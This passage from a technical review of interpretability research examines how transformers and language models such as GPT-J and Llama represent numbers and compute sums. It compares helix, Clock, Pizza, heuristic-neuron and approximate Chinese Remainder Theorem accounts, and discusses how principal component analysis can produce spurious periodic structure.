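where C is a fitted matrix with one column for each of the nine functions. The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of them do any work. They added period 100 because of its strength in the spectrum and because the number system has base 10.

The helix covers only part of what a last-digit table could contain. Functions of the last digit have nine dimensions besides the constant, and the helix includes five of them, at periods 2, 5 and 10. It omits the other four, at periods 3.33 and 2.5, although Zhou and colleagues found a spike at period 2.5 in GPT-2-XL.

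### Testing the helix by activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a model relies on one part of its signal. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum a + b and stored its signal at the position of a. They then ran it on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the signal at a′ with the stored one. If the signal carries the relevant information, the logit for the answer to a + b rises. To test a formula for the signal, they inserted the formula's prediction for a in place of the stored signal.

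They compared the helix with three substitutes: the first nine principal components of the signal, the helix without its straight line, and a polynomial of degree nine. The table gives the largest rise in the logit from each substitute at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the full signal. A value above 100% means the substitute raised the logit more than the full signal did.

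| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the full signal and beats principal components with the same number of dimensions. The formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the rest. Removing the helix's directions from the signal damaged addition about as much as removing the whole signal.

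The other rows show the limits of the claim. To solve x − a = 0, the model only has to copy a, yet the helix recovers 68% of the effect, less than the principal components do. It also recovers less than they do on division and on multiplication by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors probably contain more structure than the helix.

A polynomial of degree nine is too smooth to represent the last digit, so its failure as a baseline shows only that the model needs the last digit. A stronger baseline would be a table with free values for each units digit and each tens digit, which assumes no circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't include one. Another of their checks does favour smooth waves over digit steps. They fitted a period-100 helix to the numbers that don't end in 3 and then located the rest on it. The number 93 fell between 89 and 95, whereas a representation of the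 tens digit alone would put 93 and 95 at the same point.

### How GPT-J builds the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add by applying the Clock algorithm to each of the helix's circles. A helix in a + b was a good substitute for GPT-J's activations at the final position, where the model produces its answer. At some layers, the helix's nine functions were a better substitute than 27 principal components.

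They assign the steps to parts of GPT-J. Twenty of its 448 attention heads produce 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20 copy the helices for a and b to the final position, five write the helix for a + b to the output, and four do some of both. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two input helices into the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

When all but 4,587 of the neurons (about 1%) were held at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They also fitted the input to each of these 4,587 neurons with a straight line and four waves in each of a, b and a + b, a formula with 27 coefficients. The periods were again 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

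The neuron fits add little independent support because, as in the modular addition network, neurons that read from a periodic signal are almost certain to be periodic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition formulas to produce the helix in a + b from the helices in a and b, but they could not isolate this calculation. They treat the a + b helix as the main evidence for the Clock algorithm. However, the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, and a table of rules for the last digit could produce such waves too. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence for waves in a + b than for any particular method of computing the sum.

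The helix in a + b also worked less well as a substitute in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama's gated MLPs might be the reason. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, which a neuron in GPT-J cannot do.

They explain more concretely why a model would use waves. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Even small errors in position lead to a wrong whole number, and waves with short periods help correct these errors.

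GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The logits have a strong component with period 10, which raises the scores of the numbers ten above and below the right answer. Missed carries don't appear to explain the errors of −10, which were no more common when the units digits added up to ten or more.

### Rules in single neurons

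*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of LLaMA-3-8B, treats it as an open question whether language models compute sums by an algorithm or by heuristic pattern matching, and lists the helix as evidence for an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for heuristics. It examines GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, and two Llama 3 models.

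They found the important neurons in Llama 3 8B by patching them one at a time, and kept the top 200 in each of 16 layers for each arithmetic operation. They plotted each neuron's activity over all pairs of input numbers. One neuron was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of those numbers. Other neurons responded to only one of the two inputs, for example when the first number was even. They matched a neuron to a rule if its most active inputs overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs that satisfy the rule. Of the 3,200 neurons per operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

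Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model adds by combining many unrelated rules, each of which slightly raises the logit of the right answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics". They consider the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found real but only part of the mechanism.

Two ablation experiments tested the idea. The first switched off all neurons for one rule. Accuracy on inputs that satisfy the rule fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other inputs. For each prompt, the second removed neurons whose rules that prompt satisfies, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training checkpoint from step 23,000 onwards.

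They also looked into why the model fails on some sums. Prompts it answered wrongly had slightly more matching neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but together these neurons boosted the right answer less.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, that look more like entries in a table than points on a circle. The method replaces the neurons with features, learned components of which only a few are active at a time, and traces how the features influence one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum. Another contained a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it led to an answer ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. This division resembles approximation and classification in GPT-2-XL, although these features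 come from a different kind of analysis.

### What both readings predict

A neuron that detects a last digit can get its input from a circular representation of the number. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2πn/10) − 0.85 for a number n and outputs zero when this input is negative. The cosine is 1 when n ends in 0 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for multiples of ten. Its periodic heatmap and this simple rule both describe it correctly.

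The same holds for a group of neurons. Suppose ten neurons each respond to a different last digit r of a + b, and each writes the point (cos(2πr/10), sin(2πr/10)) when active. Exactly one neuron is active for any sum, so the group always outputs the correct point on the circle. A researcher who patches or filters this output would find a perfect wave in a + b, even though removing the neurons one by one would reveal ten independent rules.

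| Observation | Waves on a helix | Collection of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Predicted | Predicted |
| Errors are often multiples of ten | Predicted | Predicted |
| A smooth polynomial can't replace the signal for a | Predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons respond periodically to a, b or a + b | Predicted | Predicted for rules about remainders |
| Removing the neurons that match a prompt does most damage | Expected | Predicted |
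| Neurons of one period jointly produce the angle of the sum | Predicted | Not predicted |

Only the last row distinguishes the two readings, because it concerns how the neurons work together. The heuristics reading only requires the neurons' output directions to favour the right answers. The wave reading requires neurons that share a period to write to the same plane, with outputs that add up to the right angle for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues made a similar distinction for permutation networks, where two accounts of single neurons were both correct but neither explained how the neurons worked together.

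A direct comparison would take the same neurons in one model, replace each once with its fitted wave and once with its rule, and compare the accuracies on pairs not used in the fitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neurons with fitted waves and retained 75% of the original performance. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't replace them with rules.

### The 28 neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a comparison in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where they studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models place the months on a circle, which suggests addition modulo 12.

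They located the computation with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions in the signal such that swapping the values along them between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. The inputs combine in the MLP of layer 18. For 6 + 8, the signal there behaves like the ordinary number 14, and later layers convert it to February. When they moved the signal from the months question into an addition prompt, the model tended to print 14. Probes could find the circle for the answer's month only from layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the inputs, so the circle of months was real but had suggested the wrong algorithm.

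Feucht and colleagues trained probes for sines and cosines of the sum on ordinary addition prompts and recovered waves at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Llama used these decimal periods for months, weekdays and hours alike. When they set the waves to the angles for a different sum, the model's answers shifted to match, even on the calendar questions, which were not in the probes' training data. They had to make the waves ten times larger than normal for this to work well, which may mean that the model also gets information about the sum from elsewhere.

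In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly to the directions that matter for addition. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping only these 28 in that layer gave 86% accuracy, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane for its period. The planes are perpendicular to one another. When the problem is four hours after 18:00, the outputs of each group add up to a vector at the angle for 22 at that period.

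The result supports interpreting the groups as waves, though the single neurons still look like rules. On the hour questions, for example, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two factors. The first is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number of added hours leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even sums moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

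The gated MLP also computes the product of a wave in a and a wave in b that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. On the calendar questions, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends on the first input and another that depends on the second. For plain addition, both factors depend on both inputs in every neuron, so the multiplication is harder to trace. Feucht and colleagues analyzed one model and chose the neurons by a threshold, which they suspect excluded some neurons with long periods.

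### Newer models and better probes

Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic prompts and a few models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. However, random word fragments showed no comparable agreement. Shared training text may explain much of it, since Fu and colleagues found similar spikes in counts of how often numbers appear in text.

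They also designed a probe that must represent each number by sine waves whose frequencies it learns. On text from medicine, cooking and other domains, sinusoidal probes had over 80% accuracy on numbers they hadn't been trained on in nearly all layers and models, and the exceptions were mainly first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts failed on ordinary text. A periodic feature found only with prompts like "a + b =" may therefore not be the one the model uses elsewhere.

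Štefánik and colleagues' probing results also conflict with the account of gradual refinement in GPT-2-XL. Zhou and colleagues had used the logit lens and seen answers that were first roughly right and then exact. Štefánik and colleagues could read the sum accurately from earlier layers than this account implies, so the earlier inaccuracy may have come from the logit lens.

A probe can sometimes read a result that the model doesn't use. In one of their tests, a model answered only 5.9% of divisions correctly, but for 94.4% of the wrong answers, a probe on at least one layer gave the right result, though counting a hit on any layer makes success easier. They then moved the signal towards the pattern that their probes associate with the right answer, which corrected up to 42% of the division errors and 30% of the multiplication errors. Later layers can therefore use these patterns, although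 the researchers had to supply the right answer.

The helix does not fully generalize to a newer model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which reads text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. The paper used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer just before the model writes it. The 11 directions closest to Fourier waves recovered only 23% of the effect of all 22, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

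Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models that split numbers into digits to need additional algorithms. In Gemma, nine directions are enough to choose the next digit, and Juan and colleagues found that the other 13 store the rest of the number for later. When they swapped those 13 directions between two numbers with the same first digit, the model still wrote that digit, and in 77.6% of cases it continued with the second digit of the other number. The two models differ in their tokens, architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't establish why waves explain so much less in Gemma. But it shows that a helix that accounts for one model's sums can miss most of what controls the answer in another.

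## 2025 to 2026: Whether the different circuits are one algorithm

By 2024, researchers studying small networks had described the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm and the coset circuits of the permutation networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

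### One wave for each input

Their argument starts from the input that a neuron receives, before the neuron sets negative values to zero. They model this input as

cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂),

and the neuron's output weight for answer c as a positive constant times cos(w_k c + φ₁ + φ₂). They call a neuron of this form a simple neuron. It has the weights of Gromov's formula but allows learned embeddings.

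For the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues used a more complicated formula in 2023 that also contained products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The two formulas don't contradict each other, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs and McCracken and colleagues fitted their inputs. The neurons set negative values to zero, which creates products even if the input has none. Evidence for the Clock algorithm therefore depends on whether the first neuron layer's input already contains the products, because only attention could have put them there.

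To test the model, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers, using ten learning rates, many strengths of weight decay and ten random seeds for each combination. They replaced the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves and counted a combination as a success only if all ten networks kept 100% test accuracy. A large share of the combinations succeeded. In attention-free networks, waves that depended only on a or only on b were enough in every layer. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves that depended on a + b.

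The Fourier transform also accounts for the networks that Zhong and colleagues had excluded because their embeddings formed lines or Lissajous curves, so those networks don't need a separate algorithm. McCracken and colleagues repeated the principal component plots and added a spectrum for each component. The plot was a circle whenever the two components had the same frequency, and a line or Lissajous curve whenever their frequencies differed.

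### Approximate cosets

An exact coset circuit needs a frequency that shares a factor with the modulus. For example, with modulus 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every six steps. It therefore has the same value, 1, at all 11 multiples of 6, which form a coset.

With the modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives 67 different points on the circle. But adding 6 still moves a number through 66/67 of a turn, almost back to where it started. The 11 numbers −30, −24, ..., 24, 30 all have values between 0.89 and 1, so the wave barely distinguishes them. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. The near-ties in the 2023 network have the same cause, since at frequency 14 modulo 113 the answers 8 and 16 places from the right one are close to it on the circle.

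The wave is positive for 33 of the 66 numbers when the modulus is 66, and for 33 of the 67 when it is 67. A neuron that takes the wave as input therefore behaves almost identically for the two moduli, although only 66 has exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons fire on approximate cosets. As they acknowledge, the theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, because any wave is positive on one arc of the circle and an approximate coset is an arc. Their definition also sets no useful limit on the arc's length. The empirical finding is that the neurons are simple, and the theorem adds a way to describe them.

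The description fits strong firing better than weak firing. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, and a and b both lie 80° from the neuron's peak, on the same side. The neuron's input is then 0.35, out of a maximum of 2, so it fires. But a + b lies 160° from the answer whose score the neuron raises most, so the neuron lowers the right answer's score, and other neurons have to make up the difference.

### From exact to approximate remainders

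The Chinese Remainder Theorem makes it possible to work out a remainder from the remainders for smaller moduli with no common factor. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so one can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by using the remainders modulo 7 and 13. The sum leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, so the answer could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. It leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, so the answer could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

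McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn this method for composite moduli. Training 5,000 networks modulo 66 confirmed that networks prefer frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. However, a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that had no exact cosets, and neurons behaved alike at both kinds of frequency. This led to the approximate version, in which a network learns a few frequencies, uses each to favour an approximate coset containing the answer, and combines the results.

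Two frequencies modulo 13 are enough to show the idea. The table gives each candidate's score by its distance from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 | ±6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |

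The right answer leads the next-best answer by only 0.11 with either frequency alone, but by 1.31 with both. The analogy with the theorem is loose here because both waves are positive at distances 0, ±2 and ±3, so the two sets share five candidates instead of one. Choosing among the five depends on the heights of the waves, whereas the exact theorem needs only membership in a set.

### How many frequencies a network needs

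McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies the method requires. Suppose the logits are the sum of m equally strong waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) at randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p. Five frequencies suffice for p = 113, where ln p is 4.73, and nine suffice for p = 4,013. Squaring p doubles ln p, so it roughly doubles the number of frequencies needed.

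The 2023 network's five key frequencies match the predicted number, but this is weak evidence because ρ and δ are free choices. Requiring a probability of 90% instead of 50% raises the number of frequencies needed for modulus 113 to seven. The proof is also heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and treats the frequencies as random although training selects them.

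The growth rate of the number of frequencies is easier to test than the exact number. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers for moduli from 7 to 4,013 and attention-free networks for moduli from 3 to 4,999. In both, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, and the fit was very good for prime and composite moduli.

One clear exception is attention-free networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use all the available frequencies, about p/2, as the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues predicts. Adding a second layer or a learned embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The number also depends on the training method. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers modulo 31. Under standard training, the networks needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies to recover 95%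 of the accuracy. When the neurons' learning signals were equalized, they needed about ten.

Clock and Pizza networks both fit the description, since both use single-frequency neurons and sum waves over a few frequencies. The description excludes memorized tables and networks that rely on one frequency. It doesn't specify how a network combines a with b, which is how Clock and Pizza networks differ.

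### Discs and tori

The same research group studied that difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They considered all the first-layer neurons at one frequency together and asked what shape their inputs trace as a and b vary.

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, with the common value φ, the simple-neuron formula becomes

(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) cos φ − (sin w_k a + sin w_k b) sin φ.

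The phase φ differs between neurons, but the two brackets are the same for every neuron and equal twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm. Every neuron's input is therefore a weighted sum of the same two numbers. The points with these two numbers as coordinates, taken over all pairs, fill a disc.

If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine for each of a and b. The circle for a and the circle for b together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

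The theorem assumes that every neuron is simple, that φ₁ and φ₂ have the same distribution, and that they can take a continuous range of values. Under these assumptions, any imperfect match between the phases gives four dimensions, even if two of them contain almost no variance. For a neuron whose phases differ by ε, the share of the variance in those two dimensions is sin²(ε/2). If the phases are independent, this share averages one half, so the variance is spread equally over the four dimensions.

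Measurements on four kinds of network for addition modulo 59 fit this well. When a network concatenated the embeddings of a and b before the neurons, each of the first four principal components explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. When another added the embeddings, two components explained more than 99%. Two components also explained more than 99% in Model A and Model B, the original Pizza and Clock networks, which the group downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' repository. The comparison used one frequency group from each, 17 for Model A and 21 for Model B. By the formula above, a share of 99% means φ₁ and φ₂ typically differ by no more than about 11°.

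The inputs to the neurons at frequency 21 in Model B are the most direct evidence against a strict contrast between Clock and Pizza. Under the Clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues define it, these neurons should receive the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, but they receive almost exactly the midpoint.

### The comparison of 703 networks

To see whether the result was typical, the group trained 703 networks of each kind according to the appendix, or 703 in total according to the main text. They recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active and relabelled the numbers so that they could compare neurons with different frequencies. A neuron with equal phases is most active when a = b, so the distribution of these pairs shows how well the phases match.

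Most neurons in transformers peaked near the line a = b, with slightly more spread under learned attention than under constant attention. Neurons in networks with concatenated inputs peaked throughout the table. The group compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, and also applied it to the two measures from 2023.

| Networks compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
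|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and constant attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of transformer are closest to each other in every column, but gradient symmetricity still separates them clearly, with a value of 0.775 compared with 0.969 between learned attention and plain addition. The group therefore overstates the similarity when it says the two are "very close to each other under all metrics". The group interprets the 2023 measures as detectors of mismatched phases, which is plausible because a neuron with φ₁ ≠ φ₂ responds differently to changes in the two embeddings.

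They also examined 100 networks of each kind at each depth with persistent homology, which counts the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a cloud of points. A disc has no loop, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. The first layer of most transformers formed a disc. Later layers and the logits formed a disc or a circle. The group attributes the discs they checked in the logits to the method's difficulty detecting small holes.

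### Whether the Clock circuit arises in practice

*On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This claim covers only the inputs to the first neuron layer. The theorem gives no evidence for it, because the theorem assumes simple neurons. A simple neuron contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b, so this assumption already rules out the Clock circuit.

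The 703-network comparison can't test this assumption because the group assumed simple neurons when extracting the phases. If a neuron's input were a pure wave in a + b, it would be equally high at all 59 pairs with the same sum, and the procedure would still return one of those pairs as the neuron's phases. The evidence that such neurons are rare comes from the principal components and from the replacement experiments of McCracken and colleagues.

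The appendix describes an exception in networks with learned attention, where some first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b as well as the two single-input waves, all at the same frequency. The group describes attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues state the conclusion more moderately in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They find both patterns in both kinds of transformer, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits.

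Other trained networks do multiply in attention, including the diffusion model of Kim and colleagues and the 2023 transformer, which does so in two of its four heads. The diffusion model is a counterexample to the general claim that training never produces the multiplication step of the Clock algorithm. It doesn't refute the result for the four kinds of network in the comparison, because its architecture is different.

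### Differences that remain in the logits

The networks also differ in their outputs. Distance irrelevance, which measures how little the correct logit depends on a − b, is 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Subtracting the square of each value from 1 gives a rough upper limit on the share of the variation in the correct logit that depends on a − b, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B. Model B therefore shows some of the Pizza pattern but is not a pure Pizza network.

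Isolating single circles gives stronger evidence of a difference, because only Model A's accuracy on one circle depended on a − b. The disc in Model B's neuron inputs doesn't explain this result, since a disc alone should produce the same weak pairs that Model A has.

Sager and colleagues provide the clearest case of networks without the Pizza pattern. Their networks take concatenated inputs and have no attention. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network that grokked under the main training methods. With p = 31, random variation in the correct logit would give about 0.976, and a correct logit that depended only on a + b would give exactly 1. The measured values lie between the two, so they show no sign of dependence on a − b.

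They also tested whether the logits contain a hidden Pizza component. A good fit can't settle this because the two formulas overlap by 81%, so they fitted the Clock waves first and then added the Pizza waves to the same regression. This raised the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, from 0.81 to 1, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about as much as for random noise.

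The Clock waves explained only 0.42 to 0.90 of the variance, depending on the training method. The test therefore rules out the Pizza formula as an explanation for the rest of the variance but does not show what does explain it.

This result agrees with the torus account. A simple neuron's input can be rewritten as

2 cos[(w_k(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2] · cos[(w_k(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2].

The first factor is zero at a value of a − b that depends on φ₁ − φ₂. If φ₁ − φ₂ is the same in all neurons, they all fail on the same pairs, which is the Pizza pattern. If it varies, neurons fail on different pairs and compensate for one another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that independent phases lead to the Clock logits. A network can therefore have Clock logits even if it multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b only through the kink in its neurons' response.

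### Where the disagreement is about words

How many algorithms there are depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. The examples in the table come from different studies.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention | Concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical first-layer neuron | One frequency | One frequency | One frequency |
| Inputs to the first neurons | Disc | Nearly a disc, with some waves in a + b | Torus |
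| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 (Model A) | 0.85 (Model B) | 0.976–0.990 |
| Highest logit | a + b | a + b | a + b |

The top and bottom rows support one algorithm, while the middle rows support several. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the disc and the torus are implementation details.

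Their appendix refers to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical mechanism. They place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the first level. Clock and Pizza describe methods, so two networks can match at the first level and still differ at the second. Read this way, the claims of 2023 and 2025 are compatible. *On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a more specific claim, that all four kinds of network approximate a single map from the torus to the circle. However, the formula for this map is the Clock algorithm's multiplication step, and a network can approximate it in either the Clock or the Pizza way.

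Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a stricter criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, the approximate theorem isn't equivalent to the Pizza algorithm. It is a broader category that contains Pizza, since a Pizza network implements both but a torus network implements only the theorem. Sun and Toneva also argue that a definition of "algorithm" independent of any chosen level of description has absurd consequences.

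Sun and Toneva also propose a test that doesn't require knowing either algorithm. It alters the unimportant parts of one network to create variants with the same interpretation, then checks whether a second network's internal signals resemble the variants as closely as the first network's do. They calibrated it on six hand-written programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The scores showed degrees of similarity rather than a simple match or mismatch. The four programs that sort the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two programs that count.

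Sun and Toneva did not apply the test to modular addition, but it would probably separate some of these networks. It measures how well a linear map turns each signal into the other. A linear map can flatten a torus into a disc, but it cannot turn the disc back into the torus. Networks with concatenated inputs should therefore differ from both kinds of transformer, which should look similar to each other in their first layer.

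Later papers differ in their terminology. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists angle addition, Pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as three algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using the Clock algorithm.

### A measurement that would settle the factual part

The remaining factual question is whether transformers with learned attention rely on products that attention creates before the first neurons. In one frequency group of Model B, existing measurements limit these products to less than 1% of the variance, since two other components explain more than 99%.

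Even 1% could matter, because the disc's signal is weak for some pairs. If a wave in a + b held 1% of the variance in the neurons' inputs and its phase matched the output weights, it would contribute about a sixth as much to the right answer's score as the disc does when a = b, according to the integral that Yip and colleagues used for Pizza neurons. For about one pair in ten, where a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, it would contribute more than the disc. A small product term could therefore explain why Model B's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b when only one circle remains.

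An ablation could test this. A researcher would take the Fourier transform of each first-layer neuron's input over all pairs, delete the products of waves in a and b, and keep the single-input waves. They would then run the rest of the network on one circle at a time and record the correct answer's lead at each value of a − b. If the lead collapses when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the network depends on multiplication in attention, as the Clock algorithm requires. If it doesn't, the products are a side effect and the neurons do the computation.

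The replacement experiments of McCracken and colleagues come close to this test because they put pure single-input waves into the first layer. But they measure only whether accuracy stays at 100% with all frequencies present, and a network with several frequencies can lose much of the correct answer's lead at one of them without making a mistake. To find out how often attention does the multiplying, researchers would have to repeat the ablation over many random seeds and both groups' training conditions. The 2023 transformer was trained on 30% of the pairs, whereas the networks in the phase comparison were trained on 90%.

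## 2026: Periodic structure that comes from the data or from the analysis

Both sides in these disputes assumed that the waves inside a network came from some method of adding, and argued about which one. Waves can also appear in signals that have nothing to do with addition. Principal component analysis, which was used to find many of the published circles, produces waves from almost any data that vary smoothly. A language model can also learn them from its training text, where numbers end in some digits more often than others.

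### Principal components of smooth data

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the data are many recordings of the same length, and the covariance between two moments depends only on the time d between them. Call it c(d), with c(d) = c(−d). The principal components are the lists that the table of covariances turns into multiples of themselves, and a wave is always such a list. Multiplying the wave cos(wt) by the row of the table for moment s gives

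Σ c(d) cos(w(s − d)) = cos(ws) · Σ c(d) cos(wd) + sin(ws) · Σ c(d) sin(wd).

The last sum is zero because the sine changes sign when d does, and c doesn't. This leaves the original wave times a constant, whatever the function c is. The result is exact if the moments wrap round in a circle and approximate for a long stretch with two ends. The constant is the variance along that wave. If c falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest constants, so they come first.

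So the leading principal components look like oscillations even if no single recording oscillates, as Shinn showed for brain recordings in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording (2023) explain how this can mislead interpretation in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Very different data sets can share the same smooth, slow variation, and their principal components will then look alike, so the components reveal little about what generated the data. Park (2024) gives a version of the same result for physics in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, which relates the components of any system that looks the same from every lattice site to the waves that fit on the lattice.

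Small timing misalignments are enough to produce the effect. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), which should give a single component. Recording the neurons in different sessions shifts each response by a small time τ, and z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). The slope z′ is positive and then negative, so the analysis finds a second component that resembles one cycle of a wave. In real recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

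Accumulated noise can also produce periodic structure. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that if a network's activations follow a random walk from layer to layer, there is no pattern in how the layers process the data. Yet the principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions are cosines with one, two, three and more half-cycles, and the first three explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

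The circles in modular addition networks have a different origin. Their embeddings start as noise with a flat spectrum, and nothing in the task makes neighbouring numbers similar. In the table of answers, the row for 7 differs from the row for 8 in every column, just as it differs from the row for 90. Most of the 2023 evidence also came from Fourier transforms over the inputs rather than principal components. In text, however, neighbouring numbers, years and months appear in similar contexts, so a circle in a language model needs more careful interpretation.

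### Why the months form a circle

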